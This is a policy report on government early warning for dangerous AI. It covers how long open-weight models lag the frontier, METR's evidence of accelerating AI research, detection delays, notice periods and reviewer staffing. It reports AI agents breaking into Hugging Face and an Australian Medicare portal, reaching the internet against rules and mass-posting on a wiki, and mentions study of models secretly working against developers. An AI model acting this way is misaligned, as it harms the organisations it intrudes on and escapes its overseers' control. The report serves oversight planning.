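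Six or seven months is the most relevant figure for an estimate about hacking, and four is a sensible cautious one. Neither is much of a guide to the most dangerous skills. Dennison said in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. This is easier than finding the flaws unaided, but attackers could do the same.

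Closed rivals may catch up even sooner. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became generally available 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it beat Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks. An American order could cover both companies, but the United States would need China's cooperation to cover a Chinese developer.

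### What a delay can buy

For a danger that comes from outsiders using a capability, the lag sets a rough upper limit:

useful delay ≤ time until someone else offers the same capability

If the United States holds back a model for six months and an equivalent open-weight model appears after four, the last two months of the hold mainly keep the American company's customers from using its product. Holding the model back may also delay the open-weight model somewhat, because rivals cannot distill a model without access to it.

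Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them. In June 2026, one US official wanted a few weeks to strengthen the government's own defenses. Any of the estimated lags would easily allow time for that, but not for rebuilding most of a country's old software. The AI Security Institute warns that as the lag shrinks, defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The lag is less of a limit when the danger comes from the developer's own use of a model. If officials stop a company from letting a badly controlled model run its research, that model cannot do the damage, whatever other companies are doing. If those companies also have badly controlled models, officials have reason to issue further orders, but the first order is still useful.

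Both sides of the debate about slowing AI cite competition. White House AI adviser David Sacks said Kimi K3 showed that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A joint statement from AI company employees and two chief executives, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, argues that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The measured lags support the shared premise that a long delay by one country would lose much of its effect within months, but they do not show whether gaining those months would be worthwhile.

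### Whether development is speeding up

These durations all come from the past year or two, and they will mislead planners if AI is now improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most direct attempt to find out whether it is. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

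METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

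Anthropic also let METR see training records, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interview about 15 key employees, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. METR estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in research, though it called this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A government that tracked only training compute would therefore have had no sign that progress had roughly doubled.

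Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already struggled to measure this by experiment, because developers were reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.

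Outsiders can check little of the assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they relied on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but the cuts leave governments that can't see the evidence relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic's own publications would have been a worse guide, because METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly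 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Other evidence suggests slower change. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, while progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, stayed steady. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may miss the skills that developers have worked on most. METR says its own estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

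These findings can both be correct, because METR studied one company and included models that the public has not seen, while Epoch AI follows the whole field through models that it can test. Anthropic could have sped up by catching up with its competitors, or the whole field could have sped up in a way that released models do not yet show. Twice the old pace is a reasonable planning figure for Anthropic. Officials should allow for the possibility that other developers are moving at twice their old pace too, but only similar access to their data would show whether they are.

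### The same response in a shorter window

Suppose that at the old pace a dangerous capability is 180 days away, and that officials need 60 days to respond. If development doubles in speed, the capability arrives in 90 days, and the time to spare falls from 120 days to 30. The table adds an invented detection delay of 20 days and a margin of 15, which brings the total time needed to 95 days.

| Speed of development | Available time | Result |
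|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 180 days | 85 days to spare |
| 1.3 times | 138 days | 43 days to spare |
| 2 times | 90 days | 5 days short |
| 3 times | 60 days | 35 days short |
| 10 times | 18 days | 77 days short |

The first three speeds above the old pace are METR's range and central estimate. The last comes from Chan and colleagues' discussion of what might happen once AI does all AI research. Each improvement would then add to the supply of automated researchers, but further improvements would also get harder to find. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that the first effect would be stronger. If that held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Shortages of computing or data, or the length of training runs, might prevent this. METR saw no sign of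 a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

Faster progress shortens the time until a model gains a given skill, but it does not shorten a 90-day training run or a 90-day notice period. However, the model at the end of the run may be twice as far ahead of the previous one, so officials have the same number of days to assess a less familiar system. Similarly, if open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier while all developers progress twice as fast, a delay still gives defenders four months to prepare, but the capabilities they are preparing for will advance at twice the rate during that time.

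Governments can also use AI to respond faster. Chan and colleagues expect that defenses might keep pace with attacks in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. Automated testing could shorten the assessment by days. It would have saved less time in the part of the June 2026 response when the heads of several agencies approved Anthropic's changes one after another.

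## Estimating how soon a government would know

The third step is to estimate detection delay, which is close to zero when a developer gives accurate notice of a planned action. But developers can't give advance notice of an accident, and they may not know what their own models have done. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take officials to learn of such events.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

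In both cases, OpenAI agents broke into another organization's computers during internal tests. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week and removed the attacker. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on July 19, and that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, had been briefed by July 23.

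The Australian government waited much longer. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

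| Part of the delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI knew | 9 days | About 54 days |
| Until OpenAI told the victim | 1 day | About 29 days |
| Until senior officials knew | At most 2 days | 9 days |
| Total | At most 12 days | 92 days |

More than half of the Australian delay had passed before OpenAI knew of the breach. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company then emailed a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the message almost 36 hours later. They began checking it after the weekend and told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, on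 September 15, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard four days later.

A legal deadline that started at discovery could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. A direct line to the right official might have saved several of the last nine days.

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, and its public account probably helped OpenAI make the connection quickly. The Australian government noticed nothing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Better monitoring of government networks would help governments detect this kind of accident sooner, even if developers reported nothing.

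The Hugging Face figure leaves out an earlier sign. In late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how significant this was. The measurement should start in late May if a government could have had someone in place to see what that team saw. Otherwise, available time and detection delay are both eight weeks shorter, and the timing test gives the same result.

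Companies do not tell officials about every incident. OpenAI agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which they took as a sign that employees probably knew, Fortune (2026) reported. That evidence is indirect, and staff could have stopped the activity without telling anyone senior.

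All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually found, so the true average is probably longer. Three months is a reasonable planning figure for how long a government would take to learn of an accident at a developer that has given no notice. Two weeks is reasonable only if the victim is likely to notice and speak up.

### Signs that a large cluster exists

Officials have more time when they watch for preparations to build a model. Chipmakers know who their direct customers are, and a company building a data center needs land, permits and electricity. Belfield notes that satellite images often show the power source, such as gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby plant. These signs can appear a year or more before a model exists. Because construction is slow, a government loses little time by checking images once a month.

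Records of chip sales are less complete. IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles export controls, collect chipmakers' customer information in a registry. If chipmakers filed quarterly, officials might not see a sale for three months, but that delay matters little when the chips still have to be installed. The registry would miss smuggled chips and would list rented chips, like the ones Moonshot reportedly used in Thailand, under their owner's name.

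Cloud providers could fill part of this gap, because they know who is renting chips, how many and for how long. A provider that had to report very large jobs could do so within days of the start, before most of the training had happened. The report would miss a customer who used a front company or divided the work among several providers.

None of this reveals what the chips are doing. Belfield argued in 2025 that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, because it is larger than a company would want for serving customers. That argument weakens as developers use more computing to run models for longer. Even if it holds, officials would know only that some frontier work was under way, not which model to worry about.

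### What runs on it, and how capable the result is

A government can usually find out what a domestic developer is running by asking, provided that a false answer carries a penalty. Rival countries don't trust each other's answers, so they would need technical checks. IFP describes four kinds:

- Meters in a data center could record its power draw, which gives some indication of the type of work.
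- Secure features in the chips could confirm particular facts about how the owner uses them.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computation and compare results.
- An AI system that both sides trust could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these is mature. IFP says that even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them, and that most of the promising ones do not yet have working prototypes. A government making an estimate today should give them no weight.

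Even if officials knew the workload, they would still need tests of the finished model, or people who have seen such tests, to learn how capable it is. Perfect chip records would not have revealed Anthropic's recent speed-up.

| Question | Works now | Needs a law or agreement | Needs technology that is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large cluster exist? | Permits, power connections, satellite images | A full chip registry, cloud-provider reports, location checks on chips | |
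| What is it running? | Answers from cooperative developers | Compulsory notices, inspections in a rival country | Meters, secure chip features, reruns of sampled work |
| How capable is the model? | Tests and evaluators that the developer allows | Compulsory access, which the European Commission already has | AI inspectors trusted by both sides |

### What developers tell governments

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of frontier models before and during training, and to share with their home governments details they could not publish. Belfield suggests sharing the contents of the training data, among other things. For instance, a model trained on a large amount of biological sequence data may be useful for both harmful and beneficial work in biology.

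The items also let officials check one against another. The running time, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should roughly fit together, and Belfield suggests asking questions when they don't. The simplest check is:

total computing ≈ number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the developer says the run will use 10^26, more than a third of the cluster's capacity is unexplained. Failed hardware and small experiments might account for the difference, but the developer might also be training a second model.

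A notice sent before training cannot cover a skill the model develops partway through, so officials would need updates during the run. The interval between updates adds to the delay. If the developer sent an update every 30 days, officials would learn of a new skill an average of 15 days after the developer noticed it. The developer could also report urgent findings immediately, but its staff would then have to decide which findings are urgent.

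These reports remain mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report some of this information until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the voluntary arrangements already faced hurdles and predicted that they would become less adequate as companies had more to lose from transparency. It recommended that officials prepare a plan for compulsory reporting in case the voluntary arrangements failed.

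The largest gap in what a government would know is how companies use their models internally. IFP lists figures that would help outsiders follow this, such as how often humans review a model's work and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. If that lead grew, officials could notice an upgrade that involved no new training run. IFP would let companies decide whether to publish these figures, because it thinks legal mandates should focus on how companies manage risk. Voluntary figures are a weak basis for planning, since a company under pressure could stop publishing them just when they became alarming.

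### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can learn about unfinished models and internal use, which leave few traces outside the company. Six METR employees now have office space and hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

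Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. These weapons are among the dangers that governments worry about most. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

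OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that follow post-training, and Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. These tasks concern whether models behave as intended, so they may reveal little about how much a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

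Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can also request publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

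Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

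Restrictions like these could have mattered in late May, when one internal team had seen the agents' forbidden activity. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff would have had to guess which team to ask about, but one who could read internal messages might have found the activity by chance.

Even if evaluators discover a danger early, officials may not hear of it until later. Most of METR's findings have reached the public weeks after the evidence was complete.

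| METR's work | Last day covered | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of internal models at four developers | March 16 | May 19 | 64 days |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, with Redwood Research | July 13 | August 26 | 44 days |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration | October 29 | November 5 | 7 days |

The pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and coordinating with several companies takes time. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave investigators six days of supervised access, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. The seven-day gap is encouraging, but it comes from a single study at a company that had already given METR unusual access.

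Publication is also a slow way to alert a government. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator and can call a supervisor who has the power to act. METR's staff work for a nonprofit under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. The agreements' public terms do not seem to include a direct line to any government.

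Governments could create a channel for evaluators to warn them quickly. IFP recommends placing CAISI staff inside the companies. A less demanding option would be a clause allowing evaluators to tell a named official about an urgent danger the same day, without redactions or publication. This should worry companies less than publication does, since their main stated concern is that trade secrets will leak. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, have signed a White House agreement to carry out independent evaluations. Such a clause could therefore eventually cover most frontier AI development in the US. Until such a channel exists, estimates should assume that governments learn what evaluators know one to two months late.

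### Employees and incident reports

Employees can bypass all of these arrangements. California's SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection further. An employee could in principle call an official the day a problem appears, but governments can't rely on this happening, and the employee may have incomplete information or a grievance. Whistleblowers could shorten the delay, but planners should not lower their estimates on that basis.

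Incident reports are more dependable, but they come after something has gone wrong, so they mainly warn of the next incident. They also depend on what the law counts as reportable. IFP says that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. And a report to one part of government does not inform the rest. On July 31, more than a week after Kratsios's briefing became public, House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for their own briefing.

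### Watching foreign developers

Sources that depend on a developer's cooperation are much weaker abroad. An American official cannot send an evaluator to a Chinese company or expect its employees to report concerns. That leaves satellite images, chip records, and intelligence from agents and intercepted communications. IFP wants US agencies to form a joint organization that would watch Chinese AI executives, regulators and data centers and warn senior leaders. It compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA.

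Unlike satellite images, intelligence can reveal a company's plans, but it arrives irregularly. An agency might learn of a training run on the day it starts, or never. If a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model without warning, officials find out too late to stop the release.

A government that lacks intelligence on Chinese models can estimate their progress from American ones. Chinese developers have followed the American frontier by some months, so a dangerous skill in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese model later. On this reasoning, IFP estimated in August that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. The method gives only an approximate date, and it would fail if a Chinese company took the lead in some area or stole an American model's weights.

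Chinese officials also have plans for early warning. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A national emergency plan released in February 2025 had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of users' prompts and models' answers.

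Unlike the United States, China also requires a check before release. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment, which covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, and recommend compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities. Because the requirement applies to public services, officials probably learn little from it about training or internal use.

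Some Chinese organizations have gone further voluntarily. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Chinese officials may know the results, but foreign governments would need an agreement with China or espionage to learn them.

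### Who should hear what

A signal counts as detected only when it reaches someone who can use it. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the period of Executive Order 14110, proposes sending every report to one coordinating office, which would pass it to the agency responsible for the danger it describes. A report about hacking would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, and one about nuclear weapons to the Energy Department. FAS estimated that the office could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for $8 million.

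FAS wanted BIS to be the coordinator, while CNAS and IFP prefer CAISI. The government has not clearly settled the question. Executive Order 14409 gave CAISI no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. A company that discovered something alarming today might call CAISI, the NSA or a contact at the White House, and whichever it called would need time to contact the others.

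The table below combines these sources into an indicator list of the kind Grabo recommended. Lead times run from the day officials receive the signal to the model's public release, and are rough judgments based on the durations in the previous section. The recipients mostly follow IFP's proposed division of duties.

| Signal | Likely lead time | Risk of a false alarm | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
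| Large chip order or data-center permit | A year or more | Very high, since most clusters do ordinary work | BIS |
| New power supply at a foreign site | 6 months or more | High | Intelligence agencies, then BIS |
| Cloud provider reports a very large job | 2–5 months | Medium | BIS and CAISI |
| Developer's notice before a training run | 4–6 months | Low for the run, high for any particular danger | CAISI |
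| Alarming test result during training or internal use | 1–3 months | Medium | CAISI, then CISA, the NSA or the Energy Department |
| Embedded evaluator's published finding | 0–2 months | Low | CAISI |
| Employee's warning | Unpredictable | Medium | CAISI |
| Report of an incident | None for that incident | Low | CISA and CAISI |
| Intelligence about a foreign developer's plans | Days to months | High | National Security Council |

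The earliest signals are the least specific, so officials will usually want a second one before they act. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a signal appears for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A model that sets off the signal has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. If a second, independent signal with the same error rates also appears, the chance rises to about 62%. The second signal adds less when both come from the same source, as when an embedded evaluator relies on the developer's test results.

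Requiring two signals also lengthens the delay. If a test result arrives on day 5 and an intelligence report confirms it on day 40, officials who wait for both lose 35 days. They can recover some of that time by starting preparations that take little effort after the first signal, such as reserving testers and asking lawyers which powers would apply.

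## Setting a notice period and staffing the review

The fourth step of the estimate is to work out how long officials need to review a model they know about, and to set a notice period at least that long. In June 2026 the United States settled on a period of up to 30 days. Whether that is enough depends largely on how many qualified people are available when a model arrives.

### How 90 days became 30

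Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified method of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model passes the classified threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

A developer can ask for a decision on whether its model is covered while still working on it. If the model is covered, the developer can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The White House text does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

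Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers ten is still following the order. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's decision. If the decision takes a week and the developer has already fixed its launch date, 23 of the 30 days remain for the review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, because the criteria are classified. A cautious developer will therefore ask about every large model, and answering takes up some of the same experts' time.

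A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump had planned to sign the draft on May 21 but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Trump said he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

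Officials who wanted a long review feared that advanced models would make cyberattacks much faster and easier, while their opponents feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the 30-day period as a compromise between the two factions. Developers also had practical reasons to want a shorter review. Ropes & Gray mentions the risk to their intellectual property, the advantage early access could give the chosen partners, and the tendency of voluntary terms to become expected. A 90-day review would have been longer than the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so Anthropic could have had a model under review at almost all times.

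None of these accounts includes an estimate of how long a review takes, so the 30 days seems to have been negotiated, like the one-year breakout time in the Iran talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the framework could leave gaps if the review was too short to identify the risks, major developers declined to take part, or the criteria were too narrow.

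### What agencies have done since June

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework, and on August 3 the White House said it was final but did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had arranged to discuss it with industry the next day. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

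The NSA has taken a key role. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had finished, which suggests that the largest companies were taking part. A senior US official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model (ITPro, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

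CAISI's testing agreements with the five main developers predate the order, and by May it had renegotiated the older ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it keep publishing. CAISI had still not resumed publishing its reports in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

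The center does have a role in the new framework. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* also reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could shorten the path from a test result to a decision, but it could also leave the remaining testers with fewer experienced managers. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the findings.

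Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on September 29 on how companies check themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by January 31, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). None of the milestones announced that day is a deadline for notifying the government of a coming release. The order's 30 days are still the only federal figure available for planning, and it would be prudent to treat them as the most time reviewers will get.

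### Notice before an event and reports after it

In the EU, the deadline runs instead from when a model meets the criterion for "systemic risk", or when its developer learns that it will. Article 52 of the AI Act gives the developer two weeks from then to notify the European Commission. The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 proposal for notifying the US government.

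If a developer works out on January 1 that a run due to finish on May 1 will pass the threshold, it has to notify the Commission by January 15, 106 days before the model is due. The American framework may give officials less than a third as much notice, but they get a model they can test. Under the European rule, they learn only that a large model is coming. A government could usefully have both kinds of notice, reserving its testers when the first arrives and starting the review when the model is ready.

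Other deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days, and the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress.

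Senior Australian officials learned of the break-in at the country's Medicare portal after 92 days, which shows how much time such deadlines can save. The last column is only an illustration, because none of these American rules would have required a report to Australia.

| Rule | Deadline for the developer | Total delay if OpenAI had met it |
|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI took about 29 days | 92 days |
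| SB 53 | 15 days | 78 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | 7 days | 70 days |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 66 days |

Even the strictest deadline leaves a delay of more than two months, most of it from before OpenAI knew of the breach. Much also depends on when the deadline starts to run. A deadline that ran only from the end of OpenAI's investigation would have saved almost no time.

Federal agencies have since asked for reports on a wider range of events, though only voluntarily. On October 16 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. That definition seems to fit both of the OpenAI break-ins. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want companies to share information about near misses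 too, to preserve the model's weights and test environment for investigators, and to resume training only if senior leaders accept the risk. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent order told agencies to use for AI.)

Governments still need a notice period even when they have incident reports, but the reports can make the next review quicker, because testers who know how one agent escaped can check the next model for the same weakness.

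### How long a review takes

Little public evidence exists on how long government testers have spent with particular models. CAISI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and published the results on May 1, so the work took about a month at most. Anyone could download that model, so CAISI did not have to negotiate access or protect a company's secrets. American agencies had more than 25 days with GPT-5.6 before the reported green light. They spent up to 18 days on the fixes to Fable 5, which mostly concerned one weakness. Governments can therefore reasonably plan on about three weeks for a focused review, though some reviews will take longer.

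Testers spend much of their time finding out what the model can do at its best. The software around a model affects its results, so they have to try several setups to find the most effective one, as IFP explains in a paper on CAISI's budget. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, got there by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. Agents add more work because testers have to examine every step to catch mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press that an agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still reach the right final answer.

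Reviews also miss weaknesses. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 shortly before Anthropic took it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards despite all the testing before launch. Transformer also notes that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This could reflect what each body was willing to publish, but it suggests that the British tests add something.

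The order in which governments test therefore matters. Suppose a developer allows 30 days before release and each country needs 21 to test. If the Americans and British test at the same time, both finish nine days before release. If the British must wait for the Americans, they finish 12 days after release, and the Americans decide without seeing the British results. ITPro reported that the British institute was able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no access to Mythos 5.1.

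### How many people there are to do it

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The center also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings its current funding to about $15 million. Transformer reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press reported eight times the budget, a figure that differs mainly because it leaves out the loan. Either way, the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

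The European Commission put the staff of its AI Office at more than 125 in 2025. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many duties besides testing frontier models, so only some of the staff are evaluators.

IFP's cost estimates give a rough idea of how many people each proposed American budget would pay for. It puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and 18% of the new total for contracts and computing:

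cost per employee ≈ $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

| CAISI budget | Amount per year | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| Appropriation plus loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | 62 |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | 185 |
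| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 220 |

The headcounts in the last column are calculated, so the center's actual headcount may differ. For comparison with the estimate at the present budget, the British institute has more than 100 people.

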